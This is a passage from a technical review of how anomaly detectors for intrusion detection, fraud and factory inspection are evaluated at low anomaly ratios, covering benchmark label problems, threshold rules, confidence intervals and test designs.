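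One reason for the high scores is that some studies label too many nodes as malicious. DARPA's reports describe the attacks in words, so researchers have to decide which nodes took part. Bilot and Pasquier (2025) explain in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* that some studies label every node within two steps of a known attack node as malicious. Others label everything that happened in the same batch of events, or everything descended from a compromised program. These methods label thousands of nodes as malicious, but when Bilot, Pasquier and their colleagues went through the data by hand, they found between 41 and 123 in each data set.

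*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) measured how much this matters by scoring the same 994 alarms in four ways. A detector called ThreaTrace had raised the alarms among 357,173 nodes. The paper scored them against two sets of labels, ThreaTrace's own and the narrower ones made for a rival detector, Orthrus, and applied two rules to each set. The strict rule counted an alarm as correct only if the flagged node was itself labelled as malicious, while the looser rule also accepted nodes within two steps of a malicious one.

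| Labels | Malicious nodes | Precision, strict | Precision, with neighbourhood credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's | 12,852 | 0.7% (7 of 994) | 93.8% |
| Orthrus's | 46 | 0.9% (9 of 994) | 3.7% |

The 93.8% is so high because neighbourhood credit counts every malicious node near an alarm as detected. Under this rule, 994 alarms counted as 12,847 correct detections.

The strict figures are similar, but they compare very differently with chance. By ThreaTrace's labels, about 3.6% of the nodes are malicious, so 994 random alarms would hit about 36 of them. ThreaTrace's 994 alarms hit seven, about a fifth as many. By Orthrus's labels, only 0.013% are malicious, so random alarms would most likely hit none. The same ThreaTrace alarms hit nine, about seventy times the average for random alarms. Moon and colleagues don't say which labels are right.

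Narrow labels also have faults. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) compared Orthrus's labels with DARPA's reports and found that the labels omitted several documented attacks, including one that began with a phishing e-mail. Scoring a detector against these labels would count correct alarms for those attacks as false. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) also found errors and imprecise official labels in OpTC, another DARPA data set.

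Some researchers have also used the test labels to pick the best of several versions of a network saved during training, which inflated their scores. Moon and colleagues repeated the choice without those labels for two detectors on two computers. They measured attack detection precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and credits a detector for each attack in which it finds at least one node. For Velox, a simple detector by Bilot and colleagues, the score on one computer fell from 0.755 to 0.423.

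Even the better detectors gave analysts long lists to check. On the CADETS data, an average of seven of Orthrus's 100 highest-scoring nodes were malicious. An analyst would have had to check about 1,200 nodes on average to find at least one from every attack.

### Missed attacks at 8% and at 0.002%

In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested four neural detectors on four DARPA data sets, using the same labels and threshold rule throughout. They scored only processes, and set each threshold at the highest score of any normal process in a separate validation set. They also tested a simple allowlist, which flags any program whose name or location did not appear in the training data.

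The table compares the allowlist with Magic, one of the neural detectors. The shares of malicious processes and the allowlist's recalls are calculated from the paper's rounded results, so they are approximate.

| Data set | Malicious processes | Allowlist: recall, precision | Magic: AUROC, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 8% | 1%, 43% | 0.80, 0.159 |
| Theia | 0.09% | 60%, 18% | 0.98, 0.088 |
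| FiveDirections | 0.01% | 4%, 0.3% | 0.94, 0.003 |
| Trace | 0.002% | 80%, 6% | 0.997, 0.006 |

Trace has 50,000 normal processes for every malicious one, about the ratio that Axelsson assumed. Magic's AUROC there is almost perfect, but about 150 normal processes still outrank the average malicious one. That is enough to roughly explain its average precision of 0.006, without supposing that Magic scored the attack as normal.

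At its threshold, Magic found practically no malicious processes in any of the four data sets, even Cadets, where about one process in twelve was malicious. Rarity alone therefore can't explain its zero recall. The threshold was higher than the attacks' scores, which can happen at any ratio of malicious to benign processes.

Moon and colleagues explain that under this threshold rule, the size of the validation set determines the false-positive rate, and nobody chooses that rate. If new normal items resemble the N normal items in the validation set, each has a 1/(N + 1) chance of scoring above all of them. When they shrank the validation set for one detector, the typical number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the detector and its scores had not changed. The rule also sets the threshold without regard to how many attacks score above it.

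The allowlist had a higher F1 than every neural detector on all four data sets, mainly because the neural detectors flagged so little. On Trace it found most of the malicious processes, but raised about 16 false alarms for each. Guerra and colleagues don't recommend it as a defence, because an attacker can avoid it by misusing programs already on the computer. Its success suggests that these attacks were easy to spot by name, and that the benchmarks are a poor test of the benefits of learning from a graph.

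The exception was Theia, where Guerra and colleagues' own detector, Theseus, had an average precision of 0.55 even though fewer than one process in a thousand was malicious. Lowering its threshold by 40% raised its F1 from 0.25 to 0.62, well above the allowlist's 0.27, with a false-positive rate of 0.03%. Theia's logs are also the most informative of the four, with 87% of the descriptive fields filled in, compared with 24% for Cadets. Better data may have helped more than a higher proportion of malicious processes would have, although the four data sets differ in many other ways.

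Researchers also disagree about how much of an attack a detector needs to find. On Cadets, 88% of Velox's alarms were correct, but it found well under 1% of the malicious processes. Bilot and Pasquier would count this as a success if every attack triggered at least one alarm, because an analyst can start from there. Guerra and colleagues reply that the analyst must still work out what else the attacker did. Both have a point, but recall is the share of attacks detected under the first view and the share of malicious processes detected under the second, and the two figures can differ greatly.

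### Attacks on real users' computers

Staged attacks may be easier to tell apart from simulated office work than real attacks are from real office work. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University and the technology company Tencent used logs from customers of two security services. They ran five published detectors with their default thresholds on two real attacks. They also staged an attack on an isolated test computer.

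In one real attack, a thief began stealing information from a Windows computer before anyone installed a detector, so the training data contained the thief's activity. Only 16 of about 20,700 nodes in the test data were malicious, or 0.08%. In the other, intruders used a hacked cloud server to mine cryptocurrency, and about 12% of the nodes were malicious. In the staged attack, 0.19% were malicious. The last two columns of the table are for the information theft.

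| Detector | AUROC, staged (0.19%) | AUROC, mining (12%) | AUROC, theft (0.08%) | Recall, theft | False alarms, theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 19% | 7,200 |
| Flash | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 25% | 6,122 |
| Orthrus | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0% | 16 |
| Kairos | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 13% | 5,320 |
| Nodlink | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 95% | 1,543 |

Nodlink scores only processes, and in the theft 12 of about 12,200 processes were malicious. It did by far the best, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct, and all 1,543 false alarms came from one day on one computer.

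The other four detectors did about as badly when 12% of nodes were malicious as when 0.08% were. They did much better on the staged attack, even though malicious nodes were also very rare there. The attacks took place on different computers and used different techniques, so this is not a controlled test of rarity. Xiao and colleagues argue that performance depends most on whether the features a detector learns differ between attacks and normal activity. For example, the miners had disguised their commands with an unusual encoding, which Nodlink detected easily because it uses the text of commands.

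Orthrus shows the effect of the threshold again. On the staged attack it had the best AUROC of the five, but it flagged only one of the 44 malicious nodes and raised three false alarms.

Xiao and colleagues also tried training the detectors on clean data from the test computer instead of contaminated data from the victim's computer. This should have helped if the detectors had learned to treat the thief's activity as normal. It made little difference to Magic and Flash, and it helped Orthrus and Kairos somewhat, though Kairos then flagged almost everything. Nodlink's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.55, because the clean data came from a different computer and normal activity on the victim's computer now looked unusual. Training on another computer's normal activity harmed Nodlink far more than having a few malicious items in the training data.

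The false alarms support the explanation that unusual but normal items outnumber the anomalies. On a computer whose activity kept changing, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of normal items in a week without attacks. About half of Magic's and Flash's false alarms were for things that appeared only rarely in the training data. One Windows program, for instance, ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect information about the hardware. Xiao and colleagues cut Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10% by grouping similar processes and treating the common groups as harmless. Checking one process per group would also save an analyst about two-thirds of the work.

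### Fraud and factory inspection

There is much less evidence on fraud and factory inspection. Wheat and colleagues list a public data set from a Bosch production line with 1,183,747 examples, 0.6% of which are anomalies, but they give no detector's results on it. Anomalies are less rare there than in computer security. A detector as good as the ideal one in their ten-feature simulation, which missed 15% of faults at a false-positive rate of 1%, would find about 6,000 of the 7,100 faults and raise about 11,800 false alarms, or about two for each fault it found. Nobody knows whether a real detector could come close to that on Bosch's data.

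Whether two false alarms per fault is acceptable depends on what the factory does with the parts it flags. Wheat and colleagues describe a line where a worker checks parts again after an automatic inspection. If the factory throws away every part flagged by the first inspection, a false alarm wastes a good part, while the worker may still catch a fault that the machine missed. Factories also need to know whether an alarm points to the right place. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) found that in photographs of parts with small defects, only 230 of 378 alarms overlapped the defect.

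The closest result for fraud is Zhou and colleagues' test on the financial graph DGraph-Fin, where the unsupervised detectors performed at about chance level. Zhou and colleagues did not report how many accounts the detectors flagged, so we can't compare the workload with that in Xiao and colleagues' study.

### Anomalies that nobody labelled

As data become more realistic, researchers know less about the anomalies in them. The organisers of the LHC Olympics knew which collisions were anomalous because they had simulated them. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026) applies similar methods to real collisions from CMS, one of the collider's large detectors. Nobody knows whether those data contain a new particle, so researchers can check whether the selection of unusual collisions is stable, but they can't measure recall.

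Testing on real attacks has a related problem. Xiao and colleagues found the attacks by investigating alarms from a rule-based system, so their study could not include an attack that broke none of the rules. Their recall figures therefore apply only to attacks that another detector had already noticed. Their false-alarm figures are also uncertain, because some of the supposedly normal items could belong to undiscovered attacks.

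Checking a small random sample of unflagged items puts only a loose limit on how many anomalies a detector missed. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 of a million unflagged items at random and finds no anomalies. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of the unflagged items are anomalies, which still allows for about 3,000. If the detector found 100 anomalies, its recall could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%. Lowering the upper limit to 100 missed anomalies would take about 30,000 checks with no anomalies found.

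## How to test a detector at realistic ratios

Labelled anomalies let an experimenter measure recall far more precisely than searching through unflagged items does. Suppose a bank has 400 known frauds and 400,000 payments that investigators have judged honest, and wants to know how a detector would do if 0.1% of payments were fraudulent. It helps to divide the data by purpose first, because a single run on all of it would have the right ratio but could not show why the detector missed some frauds.

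| Data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 200,000 honest payments, 200 frauds | fitting |
| 50,000 honest payments | setting the threshold |
| 100,000 honest payments, 200 frauds | testing |
| the most recent 50,000 honest payments | a run with no anomalies |

Before fitting any detector, the bank should write down the anomaly ratio it expects and the number of alarms its staff can check. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* shows that changing the ratio can change which of two classifiers scores higher on F1 or average precision, so a researcher who chooses the ratio after seeing the results can choose one that favors a particular detector.

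### Vary the training and test ratios separately

To measure the effect of the training ratio, the experimenter refits the detector with different numbers of frauds in the training data and scores the same test set each time. Any change in AUROC, or in recall at a fixed false-positive rate, then comes from the training data. The effect of the test ratio on precision can be calculated from recall and the false-positive rate without refitting the detector.

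Banks that will score the same payments that they fit the detector on should run that version too, and report it separately.

An experimenter can lower the ratio by leaving out some frauds or adding honest payments. Relabelling surplus anomalies as normal, as Zhou and colleagues did, leaves mislabelled anomalies in the data. *RAD* (2026) instead changes the definition of an anomaly. It tests a detector for linked database tables on customers who unexpectedly stop buying, and makes the definition stricter or looser to get ratios of 0.5%, 1.5% and 3%. The anomalies at 0.5% are therefore rarer but also, presumably, more surprising. Varying the definition is a reasonable check on a benchmark's design, but it can't isolate the effect of rarity.

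The experimenter must also decide what to hold constant. With 200 frauds available for fitting, they can lower the fraud rate from 5% to 0.1% in two ways.

| Training ratio | Number of items fixed | Number of frauds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 frauds in 4,000 | 200 frauds in 4,000 |
| 1% | 40 frauds in 4,000 | 200 frauds in 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 4 frauds in 4,000 | 200 frauds in 200,000 |

The two columns can lead to opposite conclusions. With a nearest-neighbour detector and k = 20, masking would disappear at 0.1% in the middle column, where only four frauds remain, but could persist in the last column. The middle column fits a clinic with 4,000 patients, and the last fits a bank with millions of payments. Klüttermann and Müller varied the number of test items and the test ratio on a grid, which allows both comparisons.

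The last column is harder to interpret because a detector that sees 50 times as many honest payments may learn normal behaviour better. Fitting a clean version at each size, with the frauds left out, separates this effect from contamination. The gap between the clean and contaminated versions is the effect of contamination, and the change in the clean version from one size to the next is the effect of more data.

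When the training data contains only four frauds, the results depend on which four are drawn. The experimenter should therefore repeat the whole division, say 20 times, drawing the frauds at random (choosing them by location tests something else). Repeating five mixtures and three clean versions 20 times each makes 160 fits per detector, which takes little compute for Isolation Forest but a lot for a large neural network. Testing only the ratio expected in use and its clean counterpart reduces this to 40 fits.

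The test frauds don't need this thinning. If the detector scores each payment independently, the average recall over many small random subsets of the 200 test frauds equals the recall on all 200, so thinning only adds noise. The exception is a detector that scores its own training data. A run with four frauds then yields only four fraud scores, and 20 runs yield at most 80.

Röchner and colleagues warn that a random subset may miss an entire type of anomaly, as happened with some of ADBench's data sets. They recommend bootstrapping (resampling the data many times to see how much a result varies), but consider how to test well with very few anomalies an unsolved problem. Resampling can't add a type missing from the data, so a test report should at least list the anomaly types the data contains.

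### Set the threshold on separate normal data

After each fit, the experimenter sets a threshold using the 50,000 honest payments reserved for it. The training payments are unsuitable because a detector may give lower scores to items it has already seen. The test payments are suitable only for comparing methods. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026), a particle-physics paper, sets each method's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the test data so that their recalls are comparable, and notes that a threshold chosen this way carries no guarantee.

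For a guarantee, the simplest rule is to flag only items that score above all m reserved normal items. Suppose the bank wants a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Let q be the score that 1% of all normal items exceed. If even one of the m items scores above q, the threshold is above q too, and the rate is below 1%. The rule fails only if all m items score below q, which has probability 0.99^m. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, so

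m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The bank needs 299 normal items. For a rate F in general, it needs about 3/F.

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Normal items for 95% confidence | Normal items if the rate need only hold on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,999 |

These are minimums, and using only that many items lowers recall. With 299 normal items, the threshold has to be the highest score, which is usually well above q. In the two-curve example, typical recall would then be about 20%, compared with 37% at a false-positive rate of exactly 1%. With 3,000 normal items, the threshold can be the 21st-highest score with the same guarantee, and recall is about 32%.

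Deng shows how unstable a threshold can be when it is set with little data. Deng tested one detector three times on the same 33 small defects, changing the normal images used for fitting and for the threshold each time. Each threshold was set on 150 normal images to limit the false-positive rate to 10%. Recall on the 33 defects ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, although AUROC, measured on all the defects, stayed close to 0.974. On another data set, one of six runs had a false-positive rate of 12.3%, which can happen occasionally because the limit is guaranteed with only 95% probability.

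The last column of the table describes a weaker promise, which comes from conformal prediction. Each new item gets a p-value:

p = (1 + the number of reserved normal items that score at least as high) / (m + 1)

Flagging items with p ≤ 1% gives a false-positive rate of at most 1% on average over all the reserved samples the bank might have drawn. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents software for this and stresses that the guarantee holds for nearly any detector. But the bank has only one sample, and with 99 reserved items, the actual rate exceeds 1% for 37% of possible samples (0.99^99).

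Some users would rather limit the share of false alarms among the flagged items. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of n test items and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most αk/n, where α is the tolerated share. It then flags the k items with the smallest p-values. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows how this procedure can miss anomalies when they are rare. With 1,000 reserved items, no p-value can be below 1/1,001, so for 1,000 test items and α = 10%, the procedure flags either at least ten items or none. Under these conditions, a perfect detector always finds the anomalies if there are ten, but only 3.1% of the time if there are five.

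In general, perfectly separated anomalies are sure to be found only if the number of reserved normal items is at least

1 / (α × anomaly ratio) − 1

The reserved sample needs at least 9,999 points when the anomaly ratio is 0.1% and 99,999 when it is 0.01%. Checking the sample size requires no labelled anomalies, so it should come first. If the sample is too small, a better detector won't help.

Both kinds of guarantee assume that the reserved items are independent and resemble future normal items. Deng notes that photographs from one production batch may have to count as a single unit, and that a new camera or material requires a new threshold. Frauds mislabelled as honest payments do less harm to the guarantee, because their high scores raise the threshold, but they lower recall. At a target of 0.1%, the threshold for 50,000 payments is near the 39th-highest score, so a few dozen undiscovered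 frauds could account for most of the scores above it.

When normal data are scarce, *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) proposes using data from other product categories, some to set a candidate threshold and others to certify it. This replaces the assumption that future items resemble past ones with the stronger assumption that a new product behaves like the others.

### How many anomalies the test needs

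The same reasoning gives the uncertainty of a zero. If a detector's true recall is R, it misses all of n anomalies with probability (1 − R)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest recall that is still compatible with finding none:

R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 15% for the 19 anomalies left in the PubMed graph, 6% for the 47 left in the Twitter graph, and 45% for Enron's five outliers. A detector that finds almost half of such outliers could therefore still miss all five in Enron.

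For recall in the middle of the range, the margin of error is widest at 50%. To get within w of the true value with 95% confidence, a test needs about

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / w²

anomalies. For ten percentage points, that is 97. At a ratio of 0.1%, a random sample contains 97 anomalies on average if it has 97,000 items, and to be 95% sure of getting that many it needs about 114,000. Five points would take 385 anomalies, or 385,000 items. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the general rule that the number of labels grows in proportion to one over the ratio. The bank avoids most of this because it collected its frauds separately. Its 200 test frauds give a margin of seven points, however many honest payments accompany them.

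The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable in small samples. If a detector finds none of 19 anomalies, the interval's margin is zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of 88% recall on 30 positives. The textbook interval runs from 76% to 99.6%, while the Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary observations, runs from 72% to 95.5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods on small yes-or-no samples and recommends the Wilson interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also describes the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which is often wider than necessary. Both the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are better than the textbook one.

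None of them helps if the anomalies aren't independent. A detector may catch or miss all 40 payments by one gang together, in which case they are closer to one observation than to 40. Resampling whole gangs instead of single payments gives a more realistic margin of error.

### Calculating precision instead of measuring it

The bank can use the formula in the theory section to calculate precision at any ratio from recall and the false-positive rate, so even a balanced test set will work. Suppose a detector tested on 1,000 frauds and 1,000 honest payments has a recall of 37% and raises ten false alarms. At a ratio of 0.1%, its precision would be 3.6%. But ten false alarms are consistent with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so precision could be anywhere from 2% to 7%. The best way to narrow that range is to add more honest payments, which are easy to collect.

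*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* gives a rule for planning tests. If recall and the false-positive rate are each known to within some percentage of their own value, the error in precision at any ratio, in percentage points, is no more than the larger of those two percentages. For example, a recall of 60% ± 6 points and a false-positive rate of 0.1% ± 0.01 points are each known to within 10% of their value, so precision is known to within 10 points. If the margin on the false-positive rate grows to ± 0.05 points, which is only 0.05 points but half the rate itself, precision at a ratio of 0.145% can be anywhere from 34% to 66%.

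Discarding items until the test set has the right ratio, instead of reweighting them, wastes data. The dataset in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) had 831 records of attacked sessions and 825 of normal ones. Discarding attacks to reach a ratio of 2% would leave about 17 attacked sessions. An earlier version of the study discarded attacks this way, and its confidence interval for one detector's average precision was 2.46 times as wide as the one from reweighting the full set.

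Another of their detectors raised no false alarms on the 825 normal sessions. Its calculated precision at a ratio of 2% is therefore 100%, but they report a lower bound of 77%, based on the highest false-positive rate compatible with zero false alarms in those sessions. The same bound at a ratio of 0.1% would be about 14% by the odds formula.

The calculation is valid only if changing the ratio doesn't change the scores of anomalies or normal items. Refitting the detector on data with a different ratio breaks this condition, so the bank must measure recall and the false-positive rate again after every fit. A detector that scores items relative to the rest of the batch also breaks the condition. In a graph, for example, removing one fraudster changes the neighbourhoods of others. Such a detector must be tested on data that has the low ratio.

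The formula can also fail when the type of anomaly changes. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) report in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a medical test developed where a disease is common typically has a lower recall, but also a lower false-positive rate, where the disease is rarer. Suppose a test finds 90% of cases in a hospital and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. At a ratio of 1%, the formula predicts a precision of 15%. If the test finds 70% of cases in the general population and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people, the true precision is 26%. Relying on the hospital figures would therefore underestimate precision and overestimate recall.

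The mix of normal items can also differ between the test and real use. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. At an anomaly ratio of 2%, its precision was 11.7% if all the normal sessions were ordinary, 3.9% if all were hard, and 7.6% with the test's own mixture, in which 27% of the normal sessions were hard. Reweighting by the anomaly ratio doesn't correct a wrong mixture, but a bank that knows its real mixture can weight the groups of normal items separately.

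### A run with no anomalies

The bank should also run the whole procedure, including the threshold rule, on its most recent 50,000 honest payments. Klüttermann and Müller found false alarms on small data sets this way and call such a run a "placebo".

At a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this run should produce at most about 50 alarms, give or take 14. A count of 200 would mean that normal payments have changed since the bank set the threshold, or that the reserved payments were less independent than they seemed. A rule that flags the top 0.1% of payments will always produce 50 alarms in this run.

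*Revealing the temporal dynamics of antibiotic anomalies in the infant gut microbiome* (2025) describes a detector that found all 2,767 sudden spikes among 556,500 time points and wrongly flagged 2% of the points in a separate set with no anomalies. At that rate, the normal points in the first set would produce about 11,000 false alarms, or four for each spike. A test on anomaly-free data is easy to add because it needs no labelled anomalies, but it uses up normal data that could have been used for fitting.

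### What to report

The two-curve detector can serve as an example of a useful report. The table assumes a million items, 1,000 of them anomalies.

| Rule | Recall | Recall by chance | Precision | False alarms per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 1% | 37% | 1% | 3.6% | 27 |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 14% | 0.1% | 12% | 7.2 |
| False-positive rate of 0.01% | 4.3% | 0.01% | 30% | 2.3 |
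| Review the top 1,000 | 13% | 0.1% | 13% | 6.8 |
| Review the top 100 | 3.4% | 0.01% | 34% | 1.9 |

Flagging at random would give a precision of 0.1% in every row. The rows with fixed false-positive rates can be compared with results on other data sets, and the rows with review budgets show what the bank's staff would see. A manager might reasonably reject this detector based on the first row and accept it based on the last. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that, under a limit on false alarms, detectors with equal AUROC could differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they found.

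A test that counts only the top-scoring items needs a stated rule for ties. A detector that counts how many of 20 features are extreme has only 21 possible scores, so thousands of payments may tie at the cutoff for review. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026), which reports precision and recall for reviews of the top 1% and 5%, credits the detector with the average result of choosing at random among the tied items. If there is room to review ten more items and 50 are tied, five of them anomalies, the detector gets credit for finding one anomaly.

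When two data sets have different ratios, it is better to compare their average precision scores after recalculating both to the same ratio. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) recommends adjusting average precision for chance instead, but Richardson and colleagues found that the adjusted score still depends on the ratio.

### The cost of labels

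The most serious objection to this procedure is that few users have 400 known anomalies. A bank with none can still set a threshold, check that its reserved sample is large enough and do the clean run, but it cannot measure recall. It could look for anomalies by labelling a random sample, but labelling 97,000 payments at a minute each would take about 1,600 hours.

Marchant and Rubinstein reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which items to label. Their method samples promising items more often and updates its choices as labels arrive. It weights each label to correct for the uneven sampling, so an item with a one-in-100 chance of selection counts as 100 items. They tested it on seven data sets, using classifiers trained on labels. After 2,000 labels, its F1 estimate had the smallest or joint smallest error on six of the seven. On one data set with 1,075 non-matching pairs of records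 for every matching pair, plain random sampling had at least ten times the squared error of the targeted methods.

Suppose the bank labels the 1,000 highest-scoring items in the million and a random 10,000 of the rest. It would find 129 frauds in the top 1,000 and about nine in the random sample. Each of those nine represents about 100 frauds outside the top 1,000, so the bank would estimate recall at 13%, with a range of roughly 8% to 31%. If it instead labelled 11,000 items purely at random, it would find about 11 frauds, only one or two of them in the detector's top 1,000, and its estimate of recall would be less precise.

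The estimate is weakest where it relies on the nine frauds, because finding one more or one fewer would change it by 100 frauds. When a detector gives anomalies ordinary scores, as in absorption, they fall among the items that a score-based sample rarely includes. The method therefore saves the most labeling when the detector's scores are already informative. A bank that suspects absorption should use more of its labels on low-scoring payments, or choose some of the payments to label with a second detector of a different kind.

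## How to test for the spatial pattern of anomalies

A test with a realistic anomaly ratio can still mislead if its anomalies form a different pattern from those in real use. The bank's 200 test frauds might come from 200 unrelated thieves or from two gangs. At the same ratio and threshold, a nearest-neighbour detector could find nearly all of the unrelated thieves' frauds and none of the gangs'.

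### Patterns in feature space, graphs, images and time

Anomalies can be clustered in one space and scattered in another. If a machine overheats one night a week, the overheating readings may be nearly identical, so they form a tight cluster in feature space but lie far apart in time. A test report should therefore specify the space and include a measurement of how clustered the anomalies are in it.

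The spatial pattern depends on how close the anomalies are to each other in feature space and where they lie relative to normal items. The variance ratio that Emmott and colleagues use measures only closeness. A more local measure is the share of anomalies among each anomaly's ten nearest items. If 1% of all items are anomalies but 60% of these neighbours are, the anomalies are clustered. To measure position, an experimenter can compare each anomaly's distance to its tenth-nearest normal item with the same distance for normal items. An anomaly whose distance is larger than that of 99.9% of normal items lies in the tail or in an empty gap, while one whose distance is near the middle of the range lies inside the bulk.

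*Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* instead proposes scoring each data set by how local or global its outliers are. In gene-expression data, for example, rare cells resemble global outliers, whereas most local outliers come from noise and sequencing errors. A single score cannot show that a data set contains both kinds of outlier.

In a graph, the simplest measure is the share of an anomaly's links that lead to other anomalies, compared with the anomaly ratio. The "core" and "edge" anomalies in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues come from the largest and the smallest cluster of anomalies in attribute space, so the names do not describe position in the graph.

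For images, the useful measurements are each defect's share of the image area, its position, and how often defects occur in the same place across images. For time series, the useful measurements are the number of separate events, their lengths and the gaps between them. Röchner and colleagues note that TSB-AD already compares detectors separately on single-point anomalies and on longer sequences. To measure whether events cluster, one can divide the variance of the daily count by its mean. For 100 faults in 100 days, the result is 0 if one fault occurs every day, about 1 if the faults occur at random, and 99 if all occur on the same day.

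### Why removing anomalies changes their pattern

Suppose a data set contains 50 gangs with 300 fraudulent payments each, and an experimenter keeps one fraudulent payment in 50. Choosing them at random leaves about six payments per gang. Keeping one whole gang instead also leaves 300 payments in total, with the same anomaly ratio. With k = 20, a nearest-neighbour detector would flag the payments in the random sample but miss those from the intact gang. Fraud can be rare because there are few gangs or because each gang is small, and random thinning simulates only small gangs.

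Random thinning increases the distance between neighbouring anomalies but leaves their variance about the same, so the variance ratio would not reveal the change. If the anomalies fill a region evenly, keeping one in 50 multiplies the typical distance between neighbours by 50^(1/d), where d is the number of features. This factor is about seven with two features but only 1.5 with ten.

Random thinning also breaks up events in time. A fault that lasts 100 readings shrinks to about two isolated readings, so keeping or removing whole faults is better. In a graph, a ring of 50 colluding accounts shrinks to a single account. Photographs are an exception, since removing whole images leaves the size and position of the remaining defects unchanged.

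Randomly removing anomalies can eliminate small groups of them. If five of 500 anomalies belong to an unusual type and the experimenter keeps 50 at random, there is a 59% chance that none of the five remains. Adding normal items instead keeps all the anomalies in place, but may give those near a normal cluster closer normal neighbours. The pattern is worth measuring again after using either method.

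### Crossing three ratios with three patterns

An experimenter can separate the effects of ratio and pattern by testing every combination of the two. With 10,000 honest payments in the training set, fraud ratios of 5%, 1% and 0.1% require 526, 101 and 10 frauds. The patterns could be frauds in one tight group, scattered in the tail, and scattered close to clusters of honest payments.

Few banks have enough known frauds of each kind, but they can make artificial ones by altering real records. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) changed only one or two fields of real accounting entries. Records altered this way are more realistic than invented ones, though they may still be easier or harder to detect than real frauds.

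Each of the nine cells needs, say, 20 draws with new honest payments and new frauds. One clean fit per draw serves as the baseline for all nine cells, so the test takes 200 fits per detector. The threshold comes from separate honest payments, as in the previous section. Every cell should use the same number of test frauds, because otherwise recall would be least precise at the lowest ratio. For the tight group, the test frauds should come from the same group as the training frauds, since masking hides new members of a group that the model has learned to treat as normal.

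The table shows invented recall figures for one detector at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Pattern | Ratio 5% | Ratio 1% | Ratio 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tight group | 0% | 70% | 92% | 54% |
| Scattered in the tail | 88% | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Scattered close to normal clusters | 28% | 32% | 33% | 31% |
| Average | 39% | 65% | 73% | 59% |

The detector missed every fraud in one cell, but neither the overall average recall of 59% nor the row and column averages show this. A detector with 50% recall in every cell would have a lower average but would not miss any cell entirely. Comparing each cell with its clean fit would show how many of the misses were due to masking.

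The average within a cell can also mislead, so each cell should include the range of recall across draws. If the size of the tight group varies around k, a nearest-neighbour detector's recall could be nearly 100% in half of the draws and nearly zero in the others.

An average over cells makes sense only if its weights match the mix of frauds the bank expects. A fourth row can serve as a useful control, with randomly drawn honest payments labeled as frauds. Their recall should be about 1%, the false-positive rate, and a much higher figure would indicate a mistake in the test.

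Existing studies cover parts of this design. Emmott and colleagues aimed for five data sets per combination of their four properties. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Twitter at a ratio of 0.5%, SmoothGNN found 11 of 238 core anomalies but no edge anomalies. Gronewald and colleagues crossed three ratios with three levels of difficulty on three company ledgers, with five runs per cell. A nearest-neighbour detector had the most hits in 24 of the 27 cells. They could have saved the recall for each type of anomaly in every cell with almost no extra effort, but they kept it at only one ratio and one level of difficulty, so readers cannot tell whether a type disappeared from the list in the other cells.

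### What ADBench found for four types of anomaly

ADBench includes the best-known comparison of detectors by anomaly pattern. Han and colleagues took 47 data sets, discarded the original anomalies, fitted a statistical model to the normal items and generated new anomalies of one type at a time. The table shows how they generated each type and which of the 14 unsupervised detectors had the best average rank on it.

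| Type | How they made the anomalies | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Local | same cluster centres as normal items, five times the variance | LOF |
| Global | random values across each feature's range, widened by 10% | nearest-neighbour distance |
| Dependency | ordinary values on each feature, but unrelated to each other | nearest-neighbour distance |
| Clustered | normal clusters with their centres multiplied by five | one-class support vector machine |

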